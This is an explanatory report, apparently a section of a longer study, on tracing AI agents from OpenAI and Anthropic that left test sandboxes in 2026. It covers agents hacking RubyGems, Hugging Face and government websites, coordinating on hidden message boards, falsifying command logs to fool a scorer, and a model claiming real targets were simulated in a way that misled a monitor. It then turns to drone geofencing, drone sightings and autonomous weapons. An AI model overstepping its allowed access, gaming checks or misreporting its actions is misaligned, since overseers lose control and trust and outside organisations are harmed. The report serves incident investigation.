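RubyGems is a public library where programmers share code written in Ruby. Most of the packages arrived on 11 and 12 May, and the library's managers closed new registrations for four days. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was responsible. The purpose was also puzzling, because the agents used the packages to collect public information from British local government websites. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, could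 not establish whether the agents had also succeeded in stealing access keys.

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI agents posting on a 25-year-old wiki that people had almost stopped using. OpenAI apparently meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it, and they found a way to write anyway. They were answering timed questions in several rounds, and from 16 June, agents that met a question early posted the answer for others. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ". The researchers found about 18,000 posts, most of them on this wiki.

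People can use urlquery.net to scan a web address for signs of danger. AI agents used it to fetch material that they could not reach directly. On three occasions they also tried to hack the organisation that held the data: the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the agents' tasks were to look up facts and had nothing to do with hacking.

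The attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, was the most serious of the four. It grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off to measure what its models could do. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The agents got onto the internet, found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to get into the company's systems. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the worker processes behind its data service and downloaded four private collections of code.

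In these incidents, the agents ran commands on outside machines, but none copied its weights off OpenAI's servers, so the company could stop them there. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, and two days later it stopped all training and inference on the model mainly responsible.

Agents could still use what earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code from the earlier attack in a shared store at OpenAI and used them to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems. Notes similarly helped later agents in Zhou and Freeman's experiments.

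### Why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Together they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Figures for the other incidents are rougher. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) mentions thousands of agents on the German wiki.

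METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks soon worked out how to generate the secret code that counted as a correct answer. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for clues about the scorer. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with the codes they already had.

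Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help other agents.

OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts recording each agent's actions and written reasoning, which is much better evidence of motive than outsiders had in the other incidents. But OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the seven questions the investigators could answer, which did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, though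 METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, were unreliable because they contained steps in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Agents had developed this technique to fool the scorer rather than human investigators, and METR found only small tests of it. METR couldn't rule out larger deceptions because they would have been harder to detect. An investigator who obtains a developer's logs may therefore need a second record that the agent could not alter.

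### How outsiders linked the activity to OpenAI

Researchers outside OpenAI had no transcripts of the agents on RubyGems, the wiki or urlquery.net, so they had to work from the many public traces. Vanderbilt University, for instance, publishes statistics about visits to its website. According to Fortune (2026), agents requested one news page there tens of thousands of times, leaving their queries about FBI crime data and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

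The most obvious clues were names. Hundreds of the RubyGems packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as their author. Many agents on the wiki also used names that referred to OpenAI. These names are weak evidence on their own, because anyone can use them, including someone who wants to embarrass the company. Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through a detector of AI-written text, which rated them entirely AI-generated. They acknowledge that this suggests agents wrote the packages but doesn't show whose agents they were.

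Network addresses were more useful. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that about 98.5% of the agents' edits on the wiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, but many organisations rent computers there. Visits from addresses associated with OpenAI are more informative. They began on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, apart from a few edits in early July. On 26 June, the wiki received visits from 33 such addresses. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI found the agents' messages and probably intervened. The test could have ended on 22 June by coincidence, but the later visits would then be hard to explain unless OpenAI staff had learned of the wiki some other way.

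The strongest evidence was that agents on different sites were working on the same obscure questions in similar ways. The programmer Simon Willison finds this the most convincing part of the RubyGems case. His blog post, also called *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026), notes that the packages fetched files much like those the wiki agents had sought and used similar tricks to get them. Cable's group connected the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents in the same way. The targets, tactics and timing matched, and one technique that appeared in thousands of urlquery.net requests from mid-April almost disappeared on the day the wiki activity collapsed. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* likewise finds that most messages in another set match the wiki agents' activity in their destinations, identifiers and use of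 the same outside services.

Comparisons like these can show that several incidents probably had the same operator, but not who the operator was. To identify the operator, researchers needed OpenAI to confirm that the wiki agents were its own, which it did in September. Without that confirmation, the links between the sites would have been just as strong, but the attribution to OpenAI would have rested on names and addresses. The method also works only if the questions are unusual, because agents from several companies may attempt the same public test and so share its questions.

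### Two levels of confidence and what remains unproved

Cable and his co-authors work with Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI oversight. They published about 30,000 urlquery.net scans that may have come from agents. Their chart marks the activity from 6 March 2026 as higher confidence, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one route after another as each failed. It marks bursts of requests in November 2025 for theme-park figures and Thai government data as moderate confidence. The November requests were simpler, though they went to sources that agents also used later.

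The researchers suggest that agents may have learned to get around restrictions over successive rounds of training, but say their evidence doesn't prove this. Alternatively, OpenAI may have given newer, more capable agents the same kinds of task. Only the company's training records could show which explanation is right.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. When the wiki findings came out, a spokesperson first told reporters that the company had not had a chance to review them. Reuters quotes the company as saying that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had acted on several Australian government websites, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*. By late September it had contacted dozens of affected organisations, including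 governments and universities, according to Сизов (2026), in *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти*. It was still investigating the RubyGems report on 15 September, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*.

The Australian case shows how much public traces can miss. Cable and colleagues found no sign in the urlquery.net records that any of the three hacking attempts had worked, but warned that the records were incomplete. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had targeted four government websites and broken into one. Deutscher reports that the agents took unpublished health statistics but no patient data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that the intrusion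 happened in June and that OpenAI told the Australian government about it on 10 September.

Transluce directly linked only the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to OpenAI's agents. Nolan also attributes the attempt on the University of New Mexico to them, but Deutscher writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents were involved. It is also unclear who was behind the most recent activity. Nolan writes that it continued until at least 16 September and included a failed attempt to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. If those agents were OpenAI's, the stricter controls the company announced on 18 August had not stopped them. Nolan also writes that Transluce connected the Australian and Data USA incidents to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This appears to be a mistake, because Transluce connected them to the wiki agents, which Von Arx and colleagues believe were a separate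 group.

Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), published on 10 September, reported that agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate, though this did not amount to hacking. A second Transluce investigation, Cable, Chiu and colleagues' *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), describes failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. The researchers found no case in those records of agents obtaining non-public information. Constantin's *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archive* (2026) reports that Canada also saw no breach and that OpenAI was reviewing the findings.

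### How late developers learn what their agents did

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it should not have had. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over a server that supplied software to the tests, and they took the server offline. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the messages between agents were. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had built another message board by the next day.

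Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI wrote to it as a customer, asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents might be responsible, after an alert about a different intrusion led its staff to a store of files containing Hugging Face login details. Hugging Face had already detected the theft of two of those logins and replaced them. During its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that held the files. The companies could connect the two investigations only by comparing their evidence.

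The RubyGems case took longer to trace. The agents' largest burst of uploads was in May, but independent researchers didn't publicly link it to OpenAI until September. They reported that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI had failed to find the attack in its logs, even after the later incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. The public evidence does not show which is right.

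Anthropic also initially missed an incident involving its own agents, even though it had searched for such incidents. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

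Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The size of the search makes this result fairly reassuring, but the result depends on the scan detecting internet access and on Claude correctly judging the behaviour of its own model family.

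All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup error left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Each run involved a single instance of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence.

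In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the incident because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. A model's account of its motives is useful evidence, but investigators should test it against what the model does when the circumstances change.

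### What a worm would leave for investigators

People investigating the espionage campaign and OpenAI's agents could use a company's records, even if the company was slow to look at them or published only part of what it knew. A worm built to the published designs would leave investigators without most of these records, because it runs an open-weight model on machines it has captured.

| Evidence | Espionage campaign | OpenAI's agents | Worm using an open-weight model |
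|---|---|---|---|
| Account with the model's developer | Yes, and Anthropic could ban it | Unnecessary, since OpenAI ran the agents | None |
| Payment records | Anthropic published none | Unnecessary | None for the model, but perhaps for the attacker's first server |
| Instructions and actions | In Anthropic's logs | In OpenAI's logs, some of which agents had falsified | Only what survives on captured machines |
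| Network traces | Anthropic published none | Public logs and visits from OpenAI-linked addresses | A trail from one victim to another |
| Company that can switch off the model | Anthropic | OpenAI | None |

The most useful evidence would probably be on the infected machines. Each would contain a copy of the harness, and perhaps the attacker's original instructions or notes from earlier copies. Investigators could use these to learn the worm's purpose and to show that two infections belong to the same outbreak. But a worm that can rewrite its own code, as the Toronto one could, may also have altered its logs, and most victims would have no separate monitoring program running when it arrived.

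The laboratory versions would have been easier to trace than a finished worm. In the main Toronto runs, an investigator could have followed the copies' requests back to the first attacking machine, but a worm that runs its model on captured machines would not need that connection. Palisade's chain of copies began on a rented server. The hosting company would normally have account and payment records, though a criminal might have rented the server with a stolen card. In the eight-device test, investigators could also have looked for the separate server that directed the worm.

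A criminal would also avoid many of the mistakes that exposed OpenAI's agents, which put their developer's initials on packages and kept returning to the same odd questions. Someone launching a worm could leave out such labels or use a rival's. Matching code, stolen passwords and methods could still help investigators link the infections, but they would need other evidence, such as the first server or an informant, to find the person who started the worm.

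Investigators already face a milder version of this problem with agents that do not spread. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes an October case in which agents seemed to be searching historical newspapers through urlquery.net, and volunteers could not identify the model or its operator. In another case that month, volunteers identified the models that had tried to get around website restrictions while attempting public tests. One was GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, so they could not tell from the model alone who was running it.

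## Consumer drones, flight limits and unidentified flights

Investigators who know a drone's make and model still have to find out who was flying it. The volunteers who recognised GLM-5.2 had a similar problem. A factory-made drone may have firmware that keeps it out of restricted areas, and it may broadcast an identity as it flies, but its owner can interfere with both. In autumn 2025, airports in Denmark and Germany closed after people reported drones, and investigators often could not confirm that there had been a drone.

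### How a drone's limits work

A typical consumer drone uses satellite signals to find its position, and its geofencing software checks that position against a stored map of restricted areas. The motors will not start inside a closed area, and a drone that reaches the edge of one in flight stops and hovers. In less sensitive areas, the flight app only shows a warning, which the pilot can dismiss. A separate setting limits the drone's height above its take-off point.

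The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, introduced its geofencing system in 2013 and expanded it after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015. Kedmey (2015) reported that an update would block flights within 15.5 miles of central Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. DJI called the update mandatory but did not force most owners to install it.

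DJI drew the map and distributed new versions through the app. It could also lift a limit for a particular pilot. In some zones, anyone with a verified account could unlock the drone immediately. In the strictest zones, pilots had to apply to DJI for an unlocking licence and wait for a manual review. Aviation authorities had no part in this, so a pilot with official permission to fly near an airport still needed DJI's.

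Some owners removed the limits without DJI's permission. In 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that a community of hobbyists was disabling DJI's height limits and no-fly zones, that a company was selling modifications to do this, and that DJI was issuing updates to stop the tampering. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, a 2023 paper by Schiller and colleagues, a team of German security researchers, described 16 security flaws in DJI drones, some of which would have let a user change a drone's serial number or defeat the system that authorities used to locate it. The researchers told DJI about the flaws before publishing so that it could fix them. Neither source establishes how common such tampering is. DJI can repair a limit with an update, but owners can decline to install it.

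### DJI replaces its no-fly zones with warnings

On 13 January 2025 DJI began replacing its map of the United States with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Areas that had been closed to its drones became "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts pilots but lets them decide whether to fly on. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries, including Germany and France, in January 2024, and extended it to the rest of the EU in January 2025 (DJI, 2025).

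DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade they had not made geofencing compulsory. The old map did not always match the FAA's, which confused pilots. The FAA's automated system can approve many flights near airports instantly, but pilots then had to wait for DJI's own review, which could delay rescue services. The company denied any political motive and wrote that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk". DJI would also save money on the staff who handled unlocking, according to The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*.

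Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, criticised the move. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that he cited pilots who know little about airspace rules and evidence that geofencing had made flying safer. Others doubted DJI's stated motives. The US government had blocked some DJI imports and listed DJI as a Chinese military company, and heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* considered it unclear whether this had influenced the decision.

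Geofencing was mainly useful for stopping people who had no idea they were near a runway, though DJI is right that it cannot stop someone determined to remove it. A warning helps those unaware pilots only if they read it. DJI's description of the old system as "educational" is hard to accept for the strictest zones, where pilots could not take off without a licence. Switching to warnings also makes it harder to identify who is flying, because an application to unlock a drone near a prison gave DJI a record of who wanted to fly there, and pilots who dismiss a warning don't have to apply.

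Accident and sighting data do not show whether the change made flying more dangerous. In the best-known American collision of that month, a DJI drone damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires on 9 January, four days before the change. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but the authorities recover few of the drones, so the reports cannot show how many were DJI models that the old system would have stopped.

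Germany has had the new system for longer. The Insider, citing *Der Spiegel* and the German Aerospace Center, reports at least 226 sightings at airports in 2025 and 118 incidents in 2024. Both years came after DJI's change there, so the figures can't be used to compare the new system with the old one. The 2025 figure also includes the autumn, when people across northern Europe were watching the sky for drones.

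### What Remote ID broadcasts

DJI and the FAA cite Remote ID, which works somewhat like a car's number plate. Under the American rule, a drone with built-in Remote ID continuously broadcasts a serial number or temporary code, its position, height and speed, the time, and the position of the pilot's controller. Owners of older drones can attach a module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the controller's position. The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, usually over a few hundred metres to a few kilometres, and anyone in range with a suitable phone app can read it.

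The public cannot look up the serial number, but the FAA can match it to the name and address in its register and share these with the police. That identifies the registered owner, who may not have been the pilot, as in Lin's example of the car. The controller's position is often more useful, because an officer who receives it during the flight can find the person holding the controller.

All of this works only if the pilot complies. A drone bought second-hand may still have the previous owner's registration. Someone can switch the signal off or broadcast a false one, since the American rule does not require proof that the message is genuine. Many small drones are exempt. According to The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*, the drone in the Los Angeles collision weighed under 250 grams and may not have needed Remote ID, so the FBI expected to trace it through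 other evidence. Investigators had pieces of the drone, and by the end of January a man had agreed to plead guilty to flying it unsafely.

A missing Remote ID signal is also hard to interpret, because a light that witnesses report over a runway could be an illegal drone, an exempt one or an ordinary aeroplane. Investigators need data from other sensors to identify it before they can look for a pilot.

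### Drones built from parts

A hobbyist can assemble a drone from a frame, motors, a battery and a small computer called a flight controller, and run it on free software such as ArduPilot or PX4. The code is open source, so anyone may read, alter and share it. Universities and commercial manufacturers also use it, and users can find and fix faults that might go unnoticed in a closed product.

These programs include safety functions such as geofences, but the builder decides whether to use them and where to set the boundaries. No manufacturer draws a compulsory map, reviews applications or can push an update to every machine. A rule requiring DJI to restore its no-fly zones would therefore not affect home-built drones. It could still prevent many accidents, because most casual pilots buy a finished drone and are unlikely to build one just to avoid a geofence.

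Drones built from parts are also harder to trace. An investigator can give a factory drone's serial number to its maker and ask where the drone was sold, but a home-built drone may contain parts from half a dozen suppliers, none of whom knew what the customer was building. If the police have the wreck, payment records, fingerprints or flight data on the controller may still lead them to the builder.

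### The sightings in Denmark

Copenhagen Airport suspended flights for hours on the evening of 22 September 2025. Police said the next day that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport, according to Associated Press' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). Officials had decided against shooting at them because of the danger to people and aircraft below. Over the following days, further reports of drones disrupted other Danish airports and the air force's main fighter base at Skrydstrup.

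The first witness in Copenhagen was an airport employee who reported two large drones and said they were not toys. sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026), relaying an investigation by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet, recounts how police came to reject that report. The employee described a square machine about 1.5 metres across and a smaller, faster white one, but had never seen a real drone. Police interviewed the employee four times and had experts examine a colleague's phone video. They concluded that the large moving light was a training plane from nearby Roskilde airport and that the small zigzagging one was a reflection inside the camera lens. Another colleague's sighting later that evening was a police helicopter searching for the drones.

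After nine months of interviewing witnesses, watching video and checking air and ship traffic data, the police could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been at Copenhagen Airport. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026), in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, report that the police had no suspects and closed the case on 25 June 2026. The police also regretted how they had first described the sightings, according to Poulsen (2026), in *Politiet fortryder formulering om droner*. Explaining one video removes much of the support for the original account of a capable operator showing off, though it does not prove that no drones flew that evening.

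Investigations elsewhere in the country had similar results. B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reports that the broadcaster TV 2 asked all 12 police districts what they had found. None of the eight that had reached conclusions could say with certainty that illegal drones had flown. In South Jutland, where people had reported drones near three airports on 24 September, police quickly judged some sightings very unlikely to be drones. They investigated others thoroughly and found no proof of illegal flights that threatened security, according to Ritzau's *Politi efter mulige dronehændelser* (2026).

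The armed forces are more confident that some of the drones were real. The Danish Defence Command (Forsvarskommandoen) counts nearly 200 reports that military units made between 22 September and 6 October, in its evaluation dated 3 June 2026, *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer*. It accepts that some sightings were very probably not drones, but concludes from soldiers' accounts and technical information that several were. On 25 September, for instance, the crew of a military vessel reported seeing drones with the naked eye and through thermal equipment, and judged that four had surrounded the vessel. On 26 September, soldiers at an air base tried jamming suspected drones over about six hours and fired a shotgun at one, but nobody found a crashed drone afterwards.

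Thermal sightings are better evidence than lights in a phone video, but the published summary contains no images or recordings for outsiders to examine. According to the evaluation, the armed forces did not know how much drone activity was normal over their bases, so they could not tell how unusual the September reports were. The number of reports rose at the same time as they sent out extra observers. Until 29 September, they also filed every report as a "drone incident", whether or not anyone had checked it.

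### The shots at Borris

On 28 September, soldiers guarding Ukrainian trainees at the Borris training area fired 43 rifle shots at what they took to be a drone. The June evaluation put the shots at about 20:20, found no relevant air traffic over Borris at that time, and concluded that the soldiers were unlikely to have mistakenly fired at a crewed aircraft.

That time was wrong. On 1 October 2026 the head of the army, Peter Boysen, said that the soldiers had fired between 20:06 and 20:08, while a Norwegian passenger plane was flying over the area. B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) reports that the army based the correction on a video from 20:06 and a phone call just before 20:08. The army had used the same times in an earlier assessment but changed them in November 2025, and its new account does not explain why. According to the June evaluation,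 someone at the camp spotted a flying object at about 20:05 and checked a flight-tracking service, which indicated a commercial plane. On the corrected timeline, the soldiers opened fire within minutes of that sighting.

Boysen still thinks the targets were probably drones. The soldiers insist they fired in a different direction from the plane. The army says the plane was never in danger, because it flew at 2,100 metres and came no closer than about 2,700 metres to the soldiers, whose bullets could reach a height of about 1,900 metres.

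The witnesses put the object at a height of 150 to 200 metres and said that it filled most or all of a rifle's sight. If the sight had a field of view of five degrees, an object filling it at 150 metres would be about 13 metres wide, far larger than an ordinary drone. An airliner 35 metres long, seen side-on from 2,700 metres, would span less than one degree. The description fits neither a drone nor an airliner, which suggests that even experienced soldiers misjudged size or distance in the dark.

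### Munich, and a drone that police recovered

Munich Airport closed twice in 24 hours on 2 and 3 October 2025. A member of the Bavarian parliament asked how many drones the authorities could prove were there each day. The state government could not give a number because several people might have reported the same object and some might have mistaken other aircraft for drones, according to Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 29.10.2025* (2025). Associated Press' *Germany’s Munich Airport temporarily closed following drone reports, but nothing found* (2025) reports that new sightings interrupted flights on a Saturday night later that month, and that federal police found no drones or suspicious people.

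Drone sightings stopped traffic 14 times at Bavaria's three commercial airports between the start of 2025 and 15 June 2026, according to Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 17.06.2026* (2026). During one closure of about an hour, Munich had 33 cancelled and 114 delayed flights, and DroneXL (2026) reports that the authorities again found neither a drone nor an operator. Closing a runway may still be the right decision when a collision could kill hundreds of people, but it means that a false report can cause as much disruption as a real drone.

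Investigators had much better evidence in a later German case. In August 2026 police found a drone carrying a suspicious object at Leipzig/Halle Airport, and the state's prosecutors and criminal police announced an investigation into a find of explosives (Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Dresden und LKA Sachsen, 2026). Hansen (2026), in *Tyske medier*, reported that by 2 September Germany was describing a failed Russian drone attack and German media were reporting two suspects. A recovered drone gives investigators parts, data and perhaps fingerprints, none of which they had in Copenhagen or Munich.

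### What governments said about responsibility

Danish politicians spoke of an attack well before investigators knew what people had seen. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack yet on the country's critical infrastructure, and two days later the defence minister described the flights as part of a hybrid attack (Mehta, 2025, *Drone incursions in Denmark were 'hybrid attack'*). Hybrid attacks are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and cyberattacks. Frederiksen did not directly accuse a country. Officials suggested Russia could be responsible, although Danish military intelligence had not identified anyone, and Russia denied involvement (AFP, 2025). In October, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he suspected Russia was behind most of the flights in Germany.

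The suspicion was reasonable, since Russia was already conducting sabotage and other hostile operations in Europe. But that pattern is weak evidence about any particular sighting. When the Copenhagen case closed, Denmark's justice minister said that an adversary in hybrid warfare does not reveal itself, so some questions might remain unanswered. That is true, but finding nothing is equally consistent with there having been no drone.

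According to the Danish evaluation, responsibility matters in law because only a state can violate another state's sovereignty. The armed forces therefore need to know whom a drone belongs to before they can call its flight a violation. Until then, an unauthorised flight is ordinarily a matter for the police. Responsibility is Lin's third layer of attribution, and Danish ministers were discussing it before investigators had established the first layer.

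German crime statistics have a related weakness. The Bavarian interior ministry, replying to Köhler, Lipp and Meier (2025) in *Fragen zu Drohnenvorfällen an bayerischen Flughäfen und strategischer Infrastruktur*, explained that the national register for political crime covers only offences with an apparent political motive. The register contained 25 Bavarian cases involving drones and critical infrastructure from the first nine months of 2025. The ministry had no firm knowledge of who was behind them, so police had to judge the motive without knowing who the pilot was.

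### The rules in the United States and the European Union

American and European law both put most of the responsibility on the pilot. Neither requires geofencing that keeps a drone out of restricted areas.

| Rules | Main requirements | Do they cover a limit that the owner removes? |
|---|---|---|
| US flight rules | Permission to fly in controlled airspace; usual ceiling of 400 feet | They penalise the illegal flight, not the removal of a geofence |
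| US Remote ID rule | A working broadcast throughout the flight; tamper-resistant design | Yes for the broadcast, no for geofencing |
| US limits on foreign-made drones | No approval for most new foreign models | No |
| EU flight rules | Usual ceiling of 120 metres; compliance with national zones | Yes, if the owner flies without a required warning or identity system |
| EU product rules | Zone warnings, height limits and identity broadcasts in the main consumer classes | They bind manufacturers and sellers rather than a later owner |

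The American Remote ID rule comes closest to dealing with tampering. Manufacturers must make the identification system hard to tamper with and design the drone so that it cannot take off if the system is not working. Pilots must keep the identification signal on from take-off to shutdown. The FAA exempts home-built drones from the manufacturing requirements, but their pilots must still attach a broadcast module or fly in an approved area, unless the drone weighs 250 grams or less and is flown for recreation.

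In the EU, drones in the main consumer classes above 250 grams must warn the pilot about restricted zones and broadcast the operator's registration number. Manufacturers may add geofencing but do not have to. The broadcast must resist tampering to some degree, and pilots must keep the warning and broadcast systems active and up to date. Privately built drones can fly in the lowest-risk category without an identity broadcast if they weigh under 250 grams, or if they weigh under 25 kilograms and stay well away from people and buildings. Countries can still require the broadcast in particular zones. EU rules give people who build their own drones more room to fly without an identity broadcast than US rules do.

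American restrictions on foreign-made drones address a different danger, that a foreign government could use the drones or their data against the United States. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment for sale, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of security risks. New foreign models could no longer get approval, though in January 2026 the commission exempted some products until the start of 2027. Models already approved could stay on sale, and owners could keep flying the drones they had. People can therefore still use the DJI drones whose no-fly zones became warnings in 2025, and American-made replacements don't have to include geofencing either.

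## Autonomous weapons and human approval that can be switched off

Civil drone rules hold the pilot responsible for a flight, but a weapon that chooses its own targets has no pilot at the moment of attack. Also, unlike a hobbyist, a soldier who switches off a weapon's safety limit may be obeying orders.

### From remote control to choosing targets

The table shows several ways armed forces can divide the work between a person and a weapon's software. The last two rows describe autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

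| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | What the software does | When the weapon needs its radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The pilot, on live video | Keeps the aircraft steady | Until impact |
| Final guidance | The pilot, before the last stretch | Follows the chosen object and steers into it | Until the pilot has chosen |
| Approval | A person accepts or rejects what the software proposes | Searches for targets, proposes them and attacks if told to | Until the person has approved |
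| Supervision | The software, unless a person stops it | Searches, chooses and attacks | For as long as someone may need to stop it |
| No supervision | The software, within limits that people set beforehand | Searches, chooses and attacks | Not after launch |

Weapons that can fire without human approval have existed for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, because a crew may react too slowly. But Phalanx only defends a small area around a ship against objects flying at it. A drone that searches a road for vehicles has a much harder task, because it has to tell an army truck from a bus.

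A remotely piloted drone with no recognition software needs a person to find its targets. A drone that proposes targets and waits for approval can do everything else an attack requires. The approval may be only a step in its program or an order to the crew, and whoever controls the software or gives the orders can remove it. Armies have a reason to remove it, because jamming can cut the radio link that approval depends on. Approval can also fail as a safeguard while it is still required. Someone with a few seconds to judge each of a hundred targets may accept them all, and the records would still show that a person approved every attack.

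The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander might meet the standard by deciding where and for how long a weapon may look for targets to attack.

The *Rolling text* (2025) from the United Nations group of government experts, GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Because of the word "can", the natural reading is that the definition covers a weapon whose owner is able to switch off the approval step, even while the step is on. If the definition depended on how soldiers were using the weapon at the time, a change of settings could determine whether the rules covered the same machine. The group has agreed on the wording provisionally.

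### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya published a report that many journalists read as describing the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon. In 2020, forces of the internationally recognised government in Tripoli had driven back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes when it hits a target. According to the panel, the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and weapon.

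This is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and the panel treated its delivery as a Turkish breach of the embargo. But it is weak evidence that any of the drones chose a target by itself. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do. The panel didn't identify any strike in which a Kargu-2 had acted alone, or say that one had killed anybody. It also listed autonomous weapons together with piloted aircraft and other munitions, so a reader cannot tell which hit the convoys. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons researcher who brought the passage to wide attention in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described such an attack as possible rather than established.

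Özgür Güleryüz, chief executive of the drone's manufacturer, STM, told *Nikkei Asia* in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM's advertising had promoted autonomous hits with the help of machine learning, which seems to contradict his denial, although "autonomous" may mean only that the software steers the drone into a target the operator has chosen. STM also had an obvious interest in denying the story once it became notorious.

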